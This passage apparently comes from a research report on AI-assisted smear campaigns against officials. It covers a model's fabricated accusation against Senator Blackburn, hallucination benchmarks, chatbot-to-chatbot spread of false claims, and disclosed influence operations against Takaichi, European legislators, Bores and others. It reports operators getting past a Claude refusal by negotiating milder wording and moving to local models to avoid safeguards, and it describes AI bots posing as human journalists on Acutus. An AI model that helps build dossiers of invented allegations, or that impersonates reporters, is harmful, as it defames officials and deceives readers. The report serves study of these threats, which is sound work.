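In a second letter, on November 19, Blackburn (2025) objected that this had not contained the problem. By her account, Google had told her that hallucinations were unavoidable in all large language models and had acknowledged that developers still had full access to Gemma. Developers had already put it into hundreds of applications. She also reported that Gemini, Google's main consumer model, did not fabricate an accusation when asked the same question. She concluded that Google knew how to prevent such answers and had released Gemma without the safeguards.

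Blackburn was right about the removal. It kept casual users of one website away from the model, but Google cannot recall copies of an open-weight model that people have downloaded. Her comparison with Gemini is weaker. It shows that a finished product can avoid this particular fabrication, but one good answer is little evidence of how often Gemini makes up other claims. A small model that developers run on their own machines also may not have the same protections available.

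Blackburn also accused Google of a consistent pattern of bias against conservatives. The letters give two examples and no comparison with Gemma's answers about Democrats, so they cannot establish a pattern. Models have also invented crimes by people outside American politics. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) reports that ChatGPT falsely stated that a Norwegian man had killed two of his sons.

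Blackburn is one of the Senate's main drafters of AI legislation. She had already introduced the Kids Online Safety Act and the NO FAKES Act, which covers AI imitations of people's voices and likenesses. Both became part of the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, a proposed set of national rules that her office announced that December in *Blackburn Unveils National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The law firm Latham & Watkins, in *Trump Administration Takes Major Steps Toward Comprehensive Federal AI Regulation* (2026), called her draft the most comprehensive federal AI legislation proposed to date. Blackburn herself made the false answer widely known, and nothing in the letters, Google's statements or the press reports shows that anyone produced it to influence her work on AI, although the timing may look suspicious.

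### Five false claims in fifty

Suppose a model with 90% accuracy writes a dossier of 50 claims about an official. About five of the claims will be false, and the accuracy figure doesn't show which ones. Errors are probably more common in the claims about misconduct than in those about votes, because models do worse on subjects with little text, and much less is written about an official's alleged misconduct than about their votes.

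| Claims about Quill | Number | False | Accuracy | How to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schools, offices, votes, shares | 40 | 1 | 97.5% | Look up the official record |
| Accusations and misconduct | 10 | 4 | 60% | Often no record to look up |
| Whole dossier | 50 | 5 | 90% | |

An editor who checks ten of the 40 routine claims has a 75% chance of finding no error, and may decide that the file is accurate. Checking a vote takes a minute. But if the file reports an accusation that nobody ever made, there is no document to check, so the editor has to search court records, newspapers and ethics filings, and still can't be certain of having missed nothing. An editor short of time will be tempted to skip such claims, which are the ones an attacker most wants to publish.

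Even when each claim is very likely to be true, a long dossier will often contain a false one. If a dossier makes 50 claims and each has an independent 90% chance of being true, the chance that all of them are true is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. At 99% accuracy per claim, that chance rises to about 61%, so roughly two in five such dossiers would still contain at least one false claim.

### How often models invent facts about people

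Published hallucination rates range from about 1% to about 70%, mainly because the tests measure different things. PersonQA is an OpenAI test made up of questions about public figures, which models normally answer without web search. *OpenAI’s Latest GPT Models Show Rising Hallucination Rates, Causes Remain a Mystery* (Kicevski, 2025) reported that OpenAI's o3 model gave false answers 33% of the time on PersonQA, compared with 15% for its predecessor, o1.

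In 2025, OpenAI measured much lower error rates with web browsing switched on. On FActScore, which checks each claim in a biography separately, about 1% of the claims by gpt-5-thinking were false, compared with up to 5.7% for older models. The difference between 33% and 1% does not measure the effect of search, because both the models and the tests differed. PersonQA uses questions chosen to provoke errors, while a biography also contains easy claims, such as the person's profession. Even with search, 21% of the facts about the academics were false in one *Profiling for Pennies* run.

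Small models do badly when a question contains a false assumption. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) tested a model that runs on the user's own device with 110 such questions, including some about properties of things that do not exist. The model confidently made up answers to 69% of them, compared with about 26% for a Gemma model and 13% for a Llama model. None of the questions concerned crimes by politicians, but the results are the closest measurement of the kind of failure in Blackburn's case, and they suggest that Gemma was far from the worst small model.

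Developers can also test for invented accusations directly. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes a test, run before the open model's release, in which its developers tried to make it invent lawsuits against private individuals. The model refused the vast majority of attempts, and the remaining answers carried disclaimers or could not reasonably be linked to a real person. Results varied a lot by language and by name, so a test in English on a few well-known senators could miss important cases. Most of the models in these studies have successors, which probably make fewer such errors, though o3 did worse than the model it replaced.

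### How a false claim becomes a source

Web search helps only if the pages it finds are correct. Suppose a model invents a bribery accusation against Quill and someone publishes it on a website. A second chatbot may then find the page and cite it, and another website may publish that chatbot's answer. A researcher looking for confirmation finds two sources that both come from the same invention. *AI Gossip* (Krueger and Osler, 2025) compares this kind of transmission to gossip, which chatbots can pass to each other as well as to people.

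AI-written pages are already common among the sources that chatbots cite. Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026), in *Synthetic Sources?*, put 712 questions about politics, health and the environment to four chatbots and ran the cited pages through an AI-text detector. Of the 19,154 pages whose text they could extract, about 16% were AI-written. The share was 27.8% for Microsoft's Copilot, 14.7% for Gemini, 9.4% for Perplexity and 7.3% for ChatGPT. On political questions, AI-written pages made up 11.1% of all cited pages, including those the researchers could not read.

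These figures are probably too low. The detector correctly classified all 200 human-written texts, but it missed about 31% of articles from websites that journalists had identified as AI-written. An AI-written page may still be accurate, and the researchers did not check whether the pages were true. The audit therefore shows that text written by one model often reaches another, but not how many false claims about officials spread this way.

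*When Generated Information Returns* (Liu, 2026) simulated how false claims travel along that route. Four models wrote short articles over five rounds from a mix of true and false reports about 12 facts. In one version, each round's articles became source material for the next. In the other, the models received outside reports instead. By the last round, reusing the articles had raised the share that contained the complete false claim by about 7 percentage points and lowered the share that endorsed it by about 8. The articles typically repeated the claim as something that others had reported.

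That caution may do little to protect an official. An article stating that "some reports accuse Quill of taking bribes" doesn't endorse the accusation, but it still gives the next writer Quill's name and the alleged crime. Liu's simulation supplied three false reports for every true one, so it resembles a coordinated campaign more than ordinary news, and the results varied between facts and models. Liu also removed only the false details from the recycled articles, but this made almost no difference on the 12 facts because the outside reports kept supplying the same details. Even if Quill persuaded one website to correct its article, a chatbot could still repeat the accusation.

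## Covert smear campaigns against officials

A smear campaign has organizers, whereas nobody is known to have planned the false accusation against Marsha Blackburn. The organizers choose an official, decide what to accuse them of and set up accounts to post the accusations. Outsiders rarely see this planning, but they have an unusually full record of one campaign because its planner kept asking ChatGPT for help.

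### The plan against Sanae Takaichi

In mid-October 2025 a ChatGPT user asked for help with a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who was about to become Japan's first female prime minister. Takaichi had publicly criticized the state of human rights in Inner Mongolia, a region of northern China. The account was linked to someone associated with Chinese law enforcement, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), a report on accounts that the company had banned. The user already had six elements in mind:

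1. Post negative comments about Takaichi and amplify them.
2. Criticize her position on immigration, and send complaints to Japanese politicians from fake email accounts in the names of foreign residents.
3. Create online pressure over the cost of living, using fake accounts and local internet users.
4. Accuse her of far-right leanings.
5. Stir up anger about American tariffs, to distract from relations with China.
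6. Spread positive comments about conditions in Inner Mongolia.

Only the last element concerns the subject that started the quarrel. The others draw on arguments that people in Japan could easily have been having anyway, so a reader who saw a post about prices would have little reason to suspect that a foreign police force was behind it. The plan also needed almost no research, because it relied on Takaichi's public positions and reputation and did not require the kind of profile IcebergExplorer compiles.

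ChatGPT refused to advise on the plan. At the end of October, the same user returned and asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign. The report covered five of the six topics, leaving out Inner Mongolia. In it, the user claimed that the operation had asked Japanese influencers for support and launched a set of hashtags, including one that means "right-wing symbiont".

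The hashtag's odd wording made it easy to search for. OpenAI's investigators found small numbers of posts using it on X, Blogspot and Pixiv, a Japanese site for artists, starting in late October. Many of the accounts were created in the same weeks. One Pixiv account had posted all its cartoons on October 27, most of them labeled as AI-generated. A doctored picture on Blogspot showed Takaichi beside a representative of a nationalist group. In November, a second hashtag appeared with the same meaning in more natural Japanese. A YouTube channel used both versions under the same video, so the operators had probably noticed and corrected their mistake.

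This is good evidence that the campaign existed. The user had described its themes before the posts appeared, which would be hard for someone merely taking credit for other people's work. One of the X accounts also links the campaign to a wider effort. Before the account attacked Takaichi in November, its only activity had been a few days in January of insulting a human rights group and Li Ying, a Chinese dissident known online as Teacher Li. None of the posts OpenAI found appeared to come from its own models.

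### Four views on YouTube

Almost nobody saw the campaign. By November 28, the most popular YouTube video had four views. The posts on X and Pixiv typically got no likes or replies, and the most-viewed meme on Pixiv reached 108 people at most. Axios' *Chinese law enforcement tried using ChatGPT to discredit Japan's PM, OpenAI says* mentions that Takaichi won a landslide election a few months later.

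OpenAI probably missed some of the material, because by the user's own count the platforms removed almost 200 of the operation's accounts within the first few days. But an account that lasts a few days has little time to find readers, so the missing posts are unlikely to change the result much. The removals also show that accounts limited the operation more than writing did. A model can write another thousand posts in minutes, while a believable account takes time to build and a platform can delete it at once.

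The user's other status reports describe a much larger program, which its staff called "cyber special operations". The user said that one province had 300 people working on it and that other provinces had similar teams. Ben Nimmo, the principal investigator on OpenAI's intelligence team, called it "industrialized" in remarks to reporters quoted by Axios. Its reach was also poor. In one update the user recorded more than 50,000 posts on over 200 Western platforms, of which fewer than 150 got more than 300 shares or comments. Staff have reason to inflate the results they report to their superiors, so the real figures are probably no better.

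### What the refusal achieved

The refusal denied the user some advice and delayed the campaign by two weeks at most, if at all. The user had already written down the main ideas, and a police force with hundreds of people working on the campaign could presumably finish a plan without a chatbot.

The group could also use a different model. The status reports describe staff running Chinese open-weight models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, on their own machines. OpenAI could not confirm this, but according to CyberScoop's *Chinese group’s ChatGPT use reveals worldwide harassment campaign against critics*, the group likely prepared the Takaichi campaign with another model. Anthropic has seen some other users switch to open-source models when its safeguards or bans became too much trouble, according to Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026), and the government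 of Mali ended up running its surveillance platform locally on other models.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a commercial platform for manipulating elections, built with Claude and aimed mainly at Malaysia. Anthropic traced it to a technology company in Istanbul. The operators managed about a thousand fake X accounts and a fake news site, and produced dossiers with invented allegations against an opposition politician. Claude identified one dossier as political defamation material and refused to continue. The operators then negotiated milder wording and continued building much the same thing with Claude.

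Refusals probably matter more to someone without a government's resources, such as a lone harasser who can't run a model locally and gives up easily. That is a guess, since people who give up leave nothing for investigators to report. Even determined users put up with some refusals. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) describes operators in China who kept using ChatGPT for other propaganda after its models refused their requests for personal attacks on Li. Free Chinese models were available, and OpenAI did not know why the operators kept using ChatGPT.

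In the Takaichi case, the user's return helped investigators more than the refusal did, because it gave them the hashtag that led to the posts. If the user had done all the work on a local copy of Qwen, OpenAI would not have seen the plan or the status report and would have had no reason to search. The public record of these operations therefore consists largely of those whose operators were careless.

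Although the user was careless, OpenAI could see only part of what happened. It had the user's requests and pasted text, which it could compare with public posts. It could not see work done on other models or the platforms' own records of deleted accounts, and it could not check most of what the user said about offline events. It is unknown whether any Japanese influencer agreed to help or whether anyone emailed the fake complaints to politicians. Those emails were the part of the plan aimed most directly at people in office, and they would have left no trace on social media.

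### Flattery instead of attack

The same OpenAI report describes a quieter operation aimed at American officials, which OpenAI named "Silver Lining Playbook". A small group of accounts, probably in China, asked ChatGPT for the locations of federal offices, the number of federal staff in each state, and past interviews of certain Americans, such as Voice of America hosts. They also used it to draft emails to state-level officials and to policy analysts in business and finance, supposedly from a Hong Kong consultancy called Nimbus Hub Consulting.

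The emails offered well-paid, vaguely described consulting work, praised the recipient's experience in government, and proposed a video call. One user also wanted help installing face-swapping software for live video. The operators wrote in the simplified characters of mainland China rather than the traditional ones normally used in Hong Kong, which made the consultancy's story less believable. OpenAI thought the aim might be to recruit the officials for a foreign intelligence service.

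ChatGPT mostly complied, answering the questions from public sources and writing the drafts. An honest recruiter might have asked for the same things, and IcebergExplorer's requests got past safeguards for much the same reason. OpenAI found no evidence that any official replied and could not tell whether the operators had sent the emails.

Nothing in this operation was a smear, though the career histories behind the emails, like Monsanto's ratings, would also have suited an attacker.

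### Later campaigns against named officials

OpenAI and Anthropic rate the reach of influence operations on the Breakout Scale, published by the Brookings Institution, which runs from one to six. In Category One, an operation stays on one platform and nobody outside it passes the material on. A Category Two operation appears on several platforms, but real communities still don't spread it. A Category Three operation begins to reach real audiences, and a Category Four operation gets into mainstream media.

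| Operation | Officials or politicians targeted | Reach |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese law enforcement | Sanae Takaichi, Japan | No rating; at most 108 views found |
| Directed by the United Arab Emirates | 18 members of the European Parliament; UN investigators | Category Three |
| Commercial platform, Malaysia | An opposition politician | Category Two |
| One marketer, Kenya | Rigathi Gachagua and former president Uhuru Kenyatta | Category One |
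| Russian state-media staff | President Maia Sandu, Moldova | No rating |

Of these operations, the Emirati one is the closest to political dossiers. One person ran it with Claude, and Anthropic linked it with high confidence to government officials in the United Arab Emirates. Its declared goal was to dismantle the Muslim Brotherhood, an Islamist movement. The operator built a network of about 300 fake influencer accounts and a front organization that copied the identity of a real Swiss organization. The operator also wrote testimony for two speakers to deliver at the UN Human Rights Council, worded so that neither would mention the Emirates.

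The operator also compiled detailed personal files on the 18 European legislators and on prominent journalists, and dossiers on UN Special Rapporteurs, the independent experts who investigate human rights for the UN. These rapporteurs had criticized the Emirates' conduct in Sudan, so the purpose of the dossiers is fairly clear, unlike that of GoLaxy's profiles of Congress.

Anthropic could not confirm that the dossiers or the testimony reached the people they were meant for. Its Category Three rating rests on the social media accounts, which were active on several platforms. The Malaysian operation was also active on several platforms, but Anthropic placed it in Category Two, so the ratings are rough. They are also the wrong measure for smear campaigns against officials. If a single diplomat read a dossier on a rapporteur and quietly opposed renewing that person's appointment, the operation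 would have succeeded, but its rating would not have risen.

The Kenyan case shows how little labor a campaign can now take. One person supplied the talking points, and Claude turned them into batches of exactly 50 posts meant to look like spontaneous opinion. Some praised the energy minister for stopping a rise in electricity prices, while others claimed the opposition was falling apart. The same person also advertised shops this way. Anthropic concluded the posts never reached anyone outside a circle of fake accounts and local influencers.

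The operators in Moldova already had an audience. A former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova, a Russian state outlet, used Claude to turn local news into Russian-language articles, and also spread fabricated claims about Sandu before the September 2025 parliamentary election. The network repeated stories across several outlets so that each seemed to confirm the others. Anthropic did not measure how many people saw the claims about Sandu. It matched some of Claude's text to published material from the Russian state-media operations, ranging from a Telegram post with about 2,000 views to a script read on air.

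### Cheap posts and scarce readers

Nimmo has argued for years that AI helps with the easier part of an influence operation. In remarks published by Michigan Public (2024), Nimmo said that models write more text and translate it better, but that operators still struggle without a credible way to get it to people. That month, OpenAI reported in *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024) that its services had not significantly increased the audience of any operation it had stopped.

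A later case comes close to a controlled test. A user linked to Rybar, a Russian propaganda network, had ChatGPT write seven posts from a single prompt, and investigators found six of them on six different X accounts. One got more than 150,000 views on an account with over 600,000 followers, while another got 57 views on an account with 827. Six posts are a tiny sample, and their wording differed, but wording could hardly explain a gap of that size. OpenAI has an interest in finding that its product makes little difference, but the evidence here is X's own view counts. CyberScoop notes that Google had similarly concluded that month that most such users employ AI in limited ways to strengthen operations they already run.

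The argument is weaker when an operator can reach an audience that someone else has built. In October 2026 OpenAI banned Iranian accounts that had pitched articles to small and midsize publications under the names of seven invented journalists. It found nearly 100 of the articles in about a dozen outlets, one of which had almost 2 million Facebook followers (Antoniuk, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, 2026). The same operators' social media comments attracted little attention. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that AI had helped them write convincingly enough for legitimate outlets, which an Iranian operation would have found much harder a few years earlier (*OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns*, 2026). AI can therefore help an operator win an audience if an editor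 controls access to it and judges the writer mainly by the prose.

OpenAI also banned a group of Russian accounts that month and rated their operation Category Five, the first time it had given that rating, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). The operators claimed to have posed as a regional education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a nationalist leader whom many Poles revile. A Peruvian outlet reported that one school did hold such an event. Polish media picked up the story, and a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament responded by suggesting an entry ban for people who profess support for Bandera.

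The operation targeted Ukraine's reputation, and nobody had smeared the Polish politician, but it led a legislator to propose a policy in response to an event the operators had arranged. The key step was an email to some schools. The operators also took credit for events they had not caused, so OpenAI had to check each claimed success individually.

A campaign meant to wear down its target may not need to reach the public. The best evidence for this concerns Chinese dissidents. The user behind the Takaichi plan reported that some of them had lost followers, posted less or given up. One target was Hui Bo, a critic of the Chinese government on X. The user said operators insulted Hui until he argued back, then filed thousands of complaints that his replies broke the platform's rules. This tactic has to persuade only the platform's moderators or their software. OpenAI could not confirm the complaints,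 but it found that X had restricted Hui's account and that impostors using his name and picture came up first in searches.

An official's staff and the ethics commission are in a similar position to those moderators. The commission must deal with complaints about Marta Quill, and her staff must answer the letters, even if no voter sees them. Language models make it easy to write several hundred complaints that don't look alike, which used to be tedious.

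Dissidents are a poor guide to how officials would react, because Chinese police can visit a dissident's relatives. The user described officers putting up hostile posters near the homes of one critic's family. Even so, the X accounts of both Hui and Teacher Li were still active at the end of November 2025. A prime minister has a press office and may never hear of a meme with 108 views, but a mid-level regulator who searches for their own name has much less protection and may be the only real person who reads the posts.

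## Attacks in the political fight over AI rules

Legislators and advocates who want rules for AI face well-funded opponents with easy access to language models. The best-documented AI-written attacks in this debate appeared on an American news site with very few readers.

### The Wire by Acutus

In April 2026 Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI policy group Encode, received an email from Michael Chen, a purported reporter for a site called The Wire by Acutus. The email requested an interview for an article about an AI bill in Tennessee. It gave the article's full title in advance, framed the subject in loaded terms, and offered only a written interview. Calvin forwarded a screenshot to Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a watchdog group that investigates AI companies. Johnston (2026) explained in *The reporters at this news site are AI bots* that Chen was almost certainly a program.

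Acutus launched on December 29, 2025, and published 94 articles in less than four months. It described its work as "expert-sourced journalism" but named no owner, editor or writer. Johnston ran every article through Pangram, an AI-text detector, which flagged 69% of them as fully AI-generated and another 28% as partly AI-generated. Pangram classified only three articles as human-written.

AI detectors make mistakes, but the site's code also suggested that AI drafted its articles. The files that Acutus sends to every visitor's browser included parts of its private editing interface. To create an article, a user filled in a form with background information for the AI and suggested questions for an "AI interviewer", then clicked a button labeled "Generate Story Draft". A second button produced another draft. Other tools extracted quotes from research notes and checked the grammar.

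The site also exposed its internal records at a web address anyone could open. An automated reviewer scored each draft on style, quotes and sources, checked its facts, and proposed corrections, which a person apparently accepted or rejected. The median time between the first decision and the last was 44 seconds, too short to check an article's quotes against their sources, and publication typically followed 10 seconds later. The records don't show how long anyone had spent reading the draft beforehand. Acutus published 42 of the 94 articles with an overall verdict of "needs_revision" from the reviewer, though the verdict may not have changed after someone made the corrections.

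Many of the quotes came from other web pages. Some came from people who believed they were talking to a journalist, such as the Harvard Business School professor Joseph Fuller, who wrote on LinkedIn that he was "pleased to share" his thoughts with Acutus. Others were attributed to unnamed Republican Senate staffers and strategists, and supported whichever interest the article favored. Johnston suspects that someone fed these quotes into the system, but a model could also have invented them.

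#### Whom Acutus attacked

Only about 15% of the site's articles concerned AI. They criticized Anthropic and states that regulate AI, both Democratic and Republican, and blamed journalists and grassroots organizers for recent violence against OpenAI. The individuals they singled out were mostly advocates rather than politicians. Other articles promoted the drug, cryptocurrency and natural gas industries and several Republican Senate campaigns, attacked Democratic candidates in Michigan, and criticized the record of Scott Brown, a Republican running for the Senate in New Hampshire.

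PauseAI, which campaigns to halt development of the most powerful AI systems, had also received an email from Chen in February. According to PauseAI's *Investigation reveals AI is being used to smear safety advocates*, Chen wanted a response to an article about "escalating anti-AI radicalism". A reader commenting on Johnston's investigation complained that Acutus had published lies about PauseAI and never corrected them. Johnston mainly investigated who wrote the articles and did not systematically check whether they were true, so the evidence for astroturfing is stronger than the evidence for a smear campaign.

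The article on John Sherman, an AI-safety advocate and longtime broadcast journalist, was the most aggressive. Sherman had suggested on a podcast that people would burn down data centers if they understood the risks of AI. Acutus reported the remark, then named the clients of Sherman's video production firm, which had nothing to do with the podcast. It said it had asked each client whether they knew about the remark and "intended to continue working with his firm". It reported that one client had privately indicated that it no longer did. Acutus also named a former lieutenant governor who advises Sherman's nonprofit, and complained that she "did not denounce the calls for violence".

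This method would work just as well on an official. The request for comment, normally a courtesy, delivered an accusation to the people who paid Sherman, and the article could then treat a failure to reply as a sort of admission. A human reporter might be embarrassed to send a dozen such emails, but an agent could send them to all of Marta Quill's donors in a minute.

Acutus got almost no traffic, according to Plagiarism Today's *AI-Generated News Site Tied to PR Firm*, and published nothing new after Johnston exposed it, though it stayed online. Its operators may have been more interested in reaching chatbots than readers. The site's settings explicitly allowed AI companies' programs to collect its pages, and a file written for language models described it as "independent journalism" with a "strict zero-hallucination editorial standard". Johnston did not test whether any chatbot cited Acutus,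 but others have tried the same approach on a larger scale. *The next election influence campaign will target your AI chatbot* (Johnson, October 2026) reported on a network of fake local news sites in 14 states that researchers believe was designed to influence chatbots' answers about political races.

### Who was behind it

The code does not identify an owner. Johnston's evidence starts with Patrick Hynes, president of the Republican public relations firm Novus Public Affairs. X users had linked to Acutus only four times, and Hynes had written or retweeted two of those posts. Acutus had also quoted Hynes praising the governor of New Hampshire's housing policy, and its articles often suited Novus's clients. In January, Acutus attacked pharmacy benefit managers, the companies that manage drug coverage for insurers, ten days before President Trump signed a law to reform them. The drug makers'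 trade group, a Novus client, had lobbied for that law. The article did not quote the group, but the internal source log listed the group's statements.

Johnston's link to the AI industry was through Targeted Victory, a Republican consulting firm that is also on Novus's public client list. Its chief executive, Zac Moffatt, co-founded a super PAC called Leading the Future.

#### Leading the Future

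Leading the Future began in August 2025 as a $100 million super PAC that would "support candidates aligned with the pro-AI agenda", according to a press release quoted in *The spectacular failure of the first AI Super PAC* (Piper, 2026). Moffatt runs it with Josh Vlasto, a Democratic operative. The PAC has a Republican and a Democratic affiliate, and by mid-March 2026 it had spent about $2.9 million supporting Republicans and $2.5 million supporting Democrats, according to Popular Information's *AI industry taps January 6 operative to run $100 million campaign*.

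OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave Leading the Future $25 million. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave $25 million each, according to Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*. A sister organization, Build American AI, does not have to disclose its donors. In 2025 the two groups ran a $10 million campaign for a federal law that would override state AI laws.

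#### What the companies said

Novus, Targeted Victory and Leading the Future are connected, but a client list doesn't show who paid for an article or what a firm did for a client. Johnston still wrote that OpenAI's super PAC "appears to be funding" the site, and that OpenAI itself appeared to be doing so through super PACs and PR firms. Elsewhere in the article, Johnston wrote only that the super PAC "may be using Acutus". Landymore, in *AI Agents Linked to OpenAI Are Pretending to Be Human Journalists*, called the links to OpenAI circumstantial and "not a smoking gun". Johnston also raised the possibility that Acutus ran on OpenAI's models, which would violate the company's ban on using them for political campaigning, but presented no evidence of which model wrote the articles.

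Leading the Future replied in a statement quoted by the newsletter Obsolete. It said that it had not known about Acutus and did not use it, but that apparently "a third-party vendor used it without our knowledge". It said it had ended its relationship with the vendor, which it did not name. A contractor for the super PAC therefore probably used the site, but the statement does not establish who owned Acutus or whether Leading the Future's money paid for any of the attacks. Johnston's article includes no response from Hynes, Novus or Targeted Victory.

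OpenAI did not answer Landymore's questions before publication. On June 1 it published *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (OpenAI, 2026), which does not mention Acutus. OpenAI wrote that it had never donated to a super PAC, that the Brockmans supported Leading the Future in a personal capacity, and that it did not direct the group's activities or have "visibility into their operations". It also said groups advocating on AI should not use tactics like astroturfing.

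Nathan Leamer, who directs Build American AI, a group in the network, had described the relationship differently. On May 3 he told Transformer in a text message that four entities funded the project and that "OpenAI is just one of them". He later added that the corporate funders "all have a say", though they dealt directly with Moffatt and Vlasto. Leading the Future replied that neither it nor any affiliate had ever received money from OpenAI, and that Moffatt and Vlasto made all the decisions.

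Leamer may have been using "OpenAI" as shorthand for Brockman, in which case everyone could be telling the truth about the money. But OpenAI was closer to Leading the Future than its June statement suggested. Its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, advised the super PAC when it was starting, and neither organization denied that he had picked Vlasto to help lead it. OpenAI says that Lehane has no current involvement. Some of the people being lobbied don't seem to distinguish between the two organizations. Dave Kasten, an AI policy strategist in Washington quoted by Obsolete, said that congressional offices routinely say "OpenAI wants" and then describe what Leading the Future wants.

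### "John Doomer" and "Doomers are dumb"

Later in the spring, the journalist Taylor Lorenz and the Midas Project connected Build American AI to two anonymous accounts on X. "Doomers are dumb" mocked people who worry about AI, while "John Doomer" appeared to be one of them. According to Obsolete, John Doomer claimed that an AI apocalypse was less than 12 months away and boasted of mailing dryer lint to technology companies to sabotage their data centers' cooling. Two weeks before an attack on OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, the account posted a picture of an assault rifle with the phrase "we don't call 911".

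According to Transformer, days after OpenAI's statement against astroturfing, Build American AI admitted that one of its outside vendors was behind multiple anonymous accounts that Lorenz and the Midas Project had exposed. The admission is much firmer evidence than the client lists in the Acutus case, but it does not show who told the vendor what to write or whether anyone at Build American AI saw the violent posts in advance.

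The Tech Oversight Project's *Leading the Future Funding False-Flag Calls for Violence, Zombie Preemption Reemerges* describes personal attacks on lawmakers and advocates who had pushed for stronger oversight of AI, and memes that used pictures of people with Down syndrome to mock the industry's critics. It reports that almost all the amplification of the accounts' content came from people affiliated with Leading the Future, including Vlasto, and from the OpenAI executive Jason Kwon. The Tech Oversight Project campaigns for regulation and is not a neutral source, but the vendor's role is undisputed.

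Figures associated with the super PAC had blamed inflammatory language for the attacks on Altman, and Acutus had made a similar argument about advocates. John Doomer, an invented extremist, gave anyone making that case another violent-sounding critic to cite. The persona could also make a legislator who met with real AI-safety groups look like an ally of dangerous people, which can do more damage than an insult.

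Obsolete and Transformer do not report that a model wrote these posts. Johnston had earlier described being attacked with AI-generated tweets by a different anonymous account, and attributed that attack to the same political network. Because Johnston is both a target of the campaign and its main investigator, the attributions call for some caution. The Acutus code calls for less, since anyone could inspect it.

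### The campaign against Alex Bores

Alex Bores, a Democratic member of the New York State Assembly, sponsored the RAISE Act, the state's safety law for the most advanced AI models. When he ran for an open congressional seat in the middle of Manhattan, he became Leading the Future's top target.

The attack ads came from Think Big PAC, the super PAC's Democratic affiliate. It spent nearly $120,000 on a first ad in December 2025 and recorded another $326,000 for a second in January, five months before the primary, according to City & State's *Alex Bores vs. AI in NY-12*. Transformer later put the total spent against Bores in the millions.

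The January ad attacked Bores over immigration. He used to work for Palantir, a data company that had a contract with Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the federal agency that carries out deportations. The ad said that Bores had made hundreds of thousands of dollars "building and selling the tech for ICE, enabling ICE, and powering their deportations". Federal agents had recently killed two people in Minneapolis, and most of the Democrats in the race, including Bores, wanted to abolish ICE. As in the plan against Sanae Takaichi, the attackers chose an issue that would hurt the target with voters, regardless of their own dispute with the target.

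The ad mixed documented facts with a disputed claim, that Bores built technology for ICE, and treated both as settled. City & State had reported that Bores worked at Palantir while it held the ICE contract. Bores said that he never worked on that contract and had refused to include immigration work in a Justice Department contract that he did work on. His campaign said that a 2018 patent with his name on it was for software that read big banks' loan records. Bores also said that he left because of Palantir's work with ICE, although the controversy over that work had begun well before he left.

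Bores's campaign sent Think Big a cease-and-desist letter accusing it of "false and defamatory statements", and also wrote to the television stations. The campaign complained that the group had bought the airtime too late on a Friday for stations to pull the ad over the weekend. In response, Vlasto accused Bores of hypocrisy and demanded a full account of his job at Palantir, including the products, clients and pay. The charge of hypocrisy also applied to the attackers, since Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale had given money to Leading the Future's Republican affiliate. Vlasto pointed out that a different affiliate was running the ads.

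City & State and Transformer do not report that AI produced any of this material. A language model might have saved a researcher a few hours, but the ads did not need one. They relied on a well-known employer, a contract that journalists had already covered, and enough money to put the accusation on television.

Leading the Future said it aimed to elect candidates who favor a national AI framework. Obsolete describes the aim as intimidation and compares the group to Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that Lehane helped create and Vlasto represented as main spokesperson. Fairshake also attacked candidates over whatever would hurt them most. A person familiar with its strategy told The New Yorker that it would end the career of anyone "even slightly critical". That remark was about cryptocurrency and doesn't prove what anyone intended for Bores, but some of the same people were involved.

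Bores lost the June 2026 primary to Micah Lasher, another Assembly member. The result was strange for the industry because Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supports a moratorium on building data centers, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*. Leading the Future had spent months attacking Bores, the act's sponsor, but had endorsed the act by the primary.

Calvin told Axios that Bores had polled in single digits before the super PAC got involved, and that the backlash had brought him "within a few thousand votes of a congressional seat". Piper, writing just before the primary, also noted that Bores had gained support after coming under attack. Early on, Bores had publicly thanked the PAC for its "partnership" in raising the issue. But Calvin opposes Leading the Future. An unfamiliar candidate in a field of nearly a dozen can also rise for many reasons,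 so nobody can say how Bores would have done without the ads. When Axios asked about the defeat, Vlasto did not claim credit and said only that the group would keep backing candidates who support a national framework.

### Attacks on other people who write AI rules

The White House urged Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, to drop an AI transparency bill. Fiefia refused, criticized AI super PACs during his campaign, and won a seat in the state Senate in 2026. Axios does not describe any AI-made attack on him. An AI model did generate a false accusation against Marsha Blackburn, but there is no sign that an opponent asked for it.

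Model Republic's *Hundreds of fake accounts defended Jensen Huang and attacked lawmakers* describes more than 400 accounts that have posted thousands of times since November 2025, generally in support of the chip maker Nvidia. The accounts have attacked members of Congress who want to limit the sale of advanced chips to China. One called Senator Elizabeth Warren "pure evil". Another replied "Peabrains" to a post by the House committee on China and its Republican chairman, John Moolenaar. A third told Representative Sydney Kamlager-Dove three times in eight minutes that her post was "simply a lie". The most frequent target was Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official who advocates export controls. He received more than 100 replies from the accounts.

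X lists about 80% of the accounts as based in the United States, but warns that the location may be wrong for nearly all of them. Model Republic traces the network to an Israeli influence operation that claims to have closed. The same accounts support one side in Sudan's civil war, so the operators probably work for several clients. Nvidia said it had recently learned of the accounts and had tried without success to find out who was behind them. Posts from fake accounts aren't necessarily written by AI, and a person could type a reply as short as "Peabrains" just as quickly as generate it.

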